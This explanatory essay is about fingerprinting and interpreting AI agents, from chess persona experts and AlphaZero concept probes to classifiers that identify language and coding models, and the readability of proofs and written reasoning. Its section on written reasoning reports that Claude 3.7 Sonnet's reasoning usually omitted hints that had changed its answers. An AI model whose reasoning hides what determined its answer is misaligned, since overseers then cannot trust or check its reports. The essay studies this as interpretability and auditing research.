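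Routing weights show which experts were active, but an active expert may not have caused the move. As a simplification, suppose a model takes a weighted average of two experts' move probabilities. Expert 1 has 60% of the weight and gives move A a probability of 51%, while Expert 2 has 40% and gives move B a probability of 90%. The mixture gives A about 35% and B about 65%, so the model plays B even though the expert with more weight preferred A. If both experts had preferred the same move, removing either one might not have changed the move.

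The real model is harder to interpret because it routes separately at many points in the network and for each character of a move. The Carlsen expert may have the highest weight in one layer and the Giri expert in the next. The parts of the network without routing use an average of all five experts' parameters, so they belong to no single persona. Frisoni and colleagues accept that their evidence is statistical rather than causal. One could test whether an expert mattered for a particular move by removing that expert, or replacing it with the general model, and seeing whether the move changes.

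### Comparing chess engines

Developers of chess engines compare moves to check whether a supposedly new engine is a disguised copy of an old one. They run two engines on a fixed set of positions and count how often both choose the same move. Strong engines agree wherever one move is clearly best, so the agreement rate means little until developers compare it with the rates for engines of similar strength that they know to be independent.

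High agreement between two engines' moves may be a good reason to inspect their code, but low agreement does not show that they have separate origins. The AlphaZero runs that disagreed over the Ruy Lopez shared their program and training method, yet their moves in that position would make them look like different engines.

### Recognising language models

Language models leave similar traces in their writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With four other models, it was right 88.9% of the time even after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words, so much of the difference between models is in word choice. Accuracy was still 92.2% when another model had paraphrased the responses.

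The same four models were easier to tell apart after training to follow instructions (96.3%) than before it (87.3%). This fits the idea that further training can make models more distinct. But the prompts differed between the two groups, and the later training could have included several methods, so the result does not isolate the effect of a reward.

Telling which model wrote a response is also easier than telling how the model sampled it. The classifier was only 37.9% accurate at distinguishing responses that one model produced at five different temperatures, where chance is 20%. Temperature mainly changes how much a model's responses vary, and a single response shows little of that variation.

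More recently, *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified coding agents from what they do. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results. A company could advertise one model and secretly run another behind the same harness. To detect this, the researchers gave agents small tasks that showed whether they checked their edits, how they recovered from a temporary failure, and what they did when a test contradicted the instructions.

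Their method identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy, depending on the harness, when it had seen all of them before. When the test also included unfamiliar models from the same families, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on familiar and unfamiliar models, was about 80%. That is too low to accuse a company after one audit. Suppose the method is right 80% of the time on both kinds of model and 5% of services secretly run an unfamiliar one. In 1,000 audits, it would flag 40 of the 50 dishonest services but also 190 honest ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

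The harness also affects the fingerprint. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified 14 models from their clicks, scrolls, typing and timing on websites. The best F1 score for a single model, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 96%. But a classifier's performance fell almost to chance on a harness it had not seen. Training on data from both harnesses restored much of it, with average scores of 74% to 81%. The classifier had therefore learned how a model behaves in a particular harness, and this did not carry over to the other one.

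*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Claude 3.5 used 42 common procedures in one flexible harness but only one in a harness that prescribed the steps. Across ten combinations of model and harness, a classifier identified the agent from its sequence of actions 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Claude 4 was one of the two easiest agents to recognise, although it used fewer procedures than several older models that the classifier often confused. This fits the idea that a narrower agent can be more distinctive, but the models differ in too many other ways to show that narrowing made Claude 4 easier to recognise.

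None of these studies compares the same agents before and after reinforcement learning with everything else held fixed. One of Oderinwale's agents uses DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, and it has very recognisable habits. But it is the only agent in the study that uses its harness, so the habits could come from the model or the harness.

### The agent, its training data and the people responsible

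Style can show which agent acted if the candidates are known, there are enough choices to compare, and the reference data come from similar conditions. It can't distinguish two copies of the same model running with the same settings, because their policies are identical and their choices give no evidence of which one acted. An agent can also imitate another. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to copy a stronger one's fingerprint. They describe their own results as behavioural evidence, not proof of which model is running.

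Style can also provide clues about an agent's training data, but shared training data can make agents harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. Their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also fine-tuned two copies of one base model on responses from two different models, and the classifier could distinguish the copies 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, the source of the data shaped style more than the base model did. Oderinwale found the same kind of inheritance in actions. A coding model trained on another model's work was about half as far from its teacher as other pairs of models were from each other.

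Outside a controlled experiment, resemblance is weaker evidence of origin. When Sun and colleagues gave a classifier Grok's responses but did not include Grok among the possible answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the other models, so this shows similarity but not that Grok learned from ChatGPT's output. Tracing a single decision to particular data is even harder. If the Anand expert plays a move that the general chess model would also have played, Anand's games may have had no effect on it. A direct test would be to retrain the expert without the relevant games and check whether its choice changed.

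Identifying an agent by its style does not establish who is responsible for its actions. If two customers use the same model through the same harness, their agents have the same fingerprint, even if only one customer asked for something harmful. To assign responsibility, an investigator needs to know who gave the instructions, who granted the agent its permissions, and who could have prevented the result. That information comes from logs, contracts and testimony. Even if the Carlsen expert were identified perfectly, Carlsen would not be responsible for its blunders, since he had no part in choosing its moves.

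## Which signal leaves an agent easier to understand?

People may recognise an agent from its moves without understanding why it chose them. Researchers can look for an explanation by searching the agent's network for concepts that people know, such as a threat to the king, or by studying its play or the reasoning it writes down. No published study appears to have used either method to compare otherwise identical agents trained with the two rewards. Neither reward depends on whether people can understand the agent, so anything they can understand is a by-product of what it had to learn. Winning requires an agent to judge who is ahead, whereas playing legally requires it to know only where the pieces are and how they move.

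### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so any human concept in its network must have developed during self-play. The network passes each position through 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for concepts in the activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights so that the total matches a concept's value as closely as possible, while a penalty keeps most of them at or near zero. The probe is kept simple so that it finds information already present in the network instead of computing the concept itself.

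Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116, including forks and pins. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others, repeating this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. For concepts with a numerical value, the measure of fit was

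r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A probe's r² is 1 if it predicts perfectly and 0 if it always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was very low early in training, but it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps.

In well-trained versions of the network, probes could read Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance best in the early layers and much less well in later ones. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a simple probe can't read. Probes failed almost completely on a few concepts and did poorly on others, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. Many of the failures involved pawns. The penalty on weights may be part of the reason, because a board has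 more pawns than any other type of piece and information about them may be spread over more activations. A probe's failure is therefore only weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

Even a successful probe's errors can be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network seems to have learned to look slightly ahead.

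### The same concepts behind different openings

In a second training run from a different seed, concepts became readable at similar stages and in similar layers. AlphaZero's piece values also approached the usual textbook values across three runs. But preferences in the Ruy Lopez differed between runs, and McGrath and colleagues report many other differences in opening preferences in the published version of their study.

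These findings are compatible. A network that misjudges material will lose games whatever openings it prefers. The outcome reward therefore corrects that error, but not a preference between equally good moves, so two agents can share many concepts and still have different styles.

However, the researchers trained separate probes for each run, so the results show that both networks contained the information but not whether they stored it in the same way. The list also included only concepts that people had already defined, so the runs could still differ in others.

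Kramnik's analysis shows that an expert can learn a lot about an agent from its games alone. Before seeing the other results, he studied samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He concluded that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of material, and that the 64,000-step version's main advantage over the 32,000-step one was a better understanding of king safety. The researchers' measurements were consistent with this. Material predicted AlphaZero's evaluations early in training, while the influence of king safety and mobility grew substantially only from about 32,000 steps. But these versions differed enormously in strength (the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against its predecessor), and explaining a single move by a fully trained AlphaZero is much harder.

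### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues) therefore combines probes with tests of play in an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In this game, each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. One basic concept in Hex is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

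The researchers built 100 test positions for each concept. In the tests for bridges and similar connections, the agent won only if it answered an attack correctly. By the end of training, it could use all of these connections to win, and probes could detect them in its network. The full agent, with search, began passing the tests before the network alone could. This fits AlphaZero's training loop, in which the network learns from the search.

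Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the agent misplayed a bridge in the same positions where its network failed to represent one. So the two results could agree overall even if the concept the probe detects has no effect on the agent's move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

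v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. The result represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids.

The researchers tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from examples, and this test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

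The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also tested whether such weights affect AlphaZero's choices. Shifting the network's activations in the direction of the weights for a familiar strategic theme led it to solve more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence of cause and effect, which probes alone can't provide, but it concerns known themes and not the new concepts.

Four grandmasters took part in the teaching experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported scores are anonymous.

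| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop to e3, which is the natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster called the move "clever". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. But Schut and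 colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common. People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words.

The researchers call their study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, so the participants may simply have learned to expect surprising moves. The researchers did make such a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions.

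The preprint also suggests how an outcome reward could make play harder to follow. With no reward for a quick win, AlphaZero sometimes chooses a long manoeuvre where a person would simplify the position and finish the game. It also learned against an opponent as strong as itself. People often choose a move because it sets their opponent difficult problems, even if it is slightly worse, and an observer may look for that kind of reason in AlphaZero's play when there is none. The researchers did not train a version with a different reward to test these conjectures.

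### What networks learn from legal games

The nearest evidence on training from rules alone comes from models trained to predict moves rather than to earn rewards. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and turning over their opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small language models to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. One model learned from games of random legal moves and another from championship games. Random games contain no strategy, so only the rules help to predict them.

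The model trained on random games proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with about 5% for the model trained on championship games. Probes could also read the board more accurately from the random-game model. When the researchers changed its activations to represent a different board, its predictions changed to moves that were legal there, so the model was using the information the probes had found.

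In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models trained to predict game moves recognise when two lists of moves lead to the same position, and when they lead to positions with different legal continuations. The model trained on random games did so almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games often failed. Strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so a model can predict many of their moves without learning all the rules. But the set of random games was also more than a hundred times larger, which may explain some of the difference.

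A legality reward might teach a model less about the board than random games do. A model has to give some probability to every legal move to predict random games well, but it can earn the full legality reward by finding just one legal move in each position, which would require a less complete picture of the board.

The persona experts had learned about the board before their legality training. Frisoni and colleagues built them from a model that Adam Karvonen had trained to predict moves in online games. Although that model was given only the moves, Karvonen's probes identified what was on about 99% of the squares and told weak players from strong ones about nine times in ten. Training on human games encourages a network to represent a player's skill because that helps to predict the player's next move, but a legality reward doesn't encourage this.

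It is unknown whether this information survived the experts' legality training. Frisoni and colleagues compared the experts' activations after imitation training but before legality training. The activations of any two experts differed more on games by either expert's grandmaster than on games by other players, especially in the upper-middle layers. Repeating the comparison after legality training would show whether the reward had made the personas less distinct inside the networks, even if the experts' moves looked the same as before.

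### A valid proof can be unreadable

Some work that passes a validity check is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI model, Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The next day, the developers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved this statement, and that the proof was valid. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers also accepted the full proof. None of these checks tested whether a person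 can follow the argument.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

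Rubinstein also checked a shortened, 76,000-line version of the proof, posted on 25 November. It is less than half a per cent of the original length, but both versions pass, so a reward based only on whether Lean accepts a proof would be the same for both. Such a reward does nothing to prevent proofs from becoming longer or more obscure, though this example does not show that training with it makes them so.

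A Lean proof is still easier to inspect than AlphaZero's network, because every step is written down. But the main ideas are hard to see among millions of correct steps. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years.

### Written reasoning

Language models that solve problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly encourage readable reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, saw the effect in 2025 with R1-Zero, which it trained with rewards for correct answers and a simple format, without first training it on worked examples. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced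 performance.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. Rewarding solutions that a weaker model could verify made them easier to check but somewhat reduced accuracy. The reward can therefore be changed to favour readability, but checking the final answer is not enough by itself.

Readable reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Further training on final answers at first made the model mention hints more often, but the improvement soon levelled off.

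### Does a familiar persona explain a move?

Frisoni and colleagues give an example of tracing moves to personas. In one game, their combined model castled queenside, which often leads to sharp play, when experts associated with attacking chess had the most weight. Later, the weight shifted towards more tactical experts before the model gave up material for an attack.

A familiar persona can help an observer form expectations, but only to a limited extent. If a model imitates an attacking player, an opponent may do well to prepare for an attack. But even someone who knew exactly what Carlsen would play would predict the Carlsen expert's move only about half the time.

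An observer can predict an agent's moves without being able to explain them. Suppose two noughts-and-crosses programs always open in the corner. One looks the move up in a table, and the other calculates every possible game. They play identically on an ordinary board, but only the second could adapt if the rules changed. An observer who had watched a thousand games could predict both programs perfectly without knowing which was which.

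The same problem arises with the castling move. We can't tell from "It castled because it plays like an attacker" whether the model had found a particular attack, recognised a common pattern, or copied a sequence from its training games. Changing the position could help separate these possibilities. If moving one pawn made the attack fail and the model still castled, it probably didn't choose the move by calculating that attack. Frisoni and colleagues do not report such a test.

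AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, by contrast, was part of a plan that was unfamiliar to the grandmaster and matched no known player's style, but seeing the role of the pawn on h6 made its purpose clear. A reader can tell from this kind of explanation what would change the move, but cannot tell that from the name of a player with a similar style.
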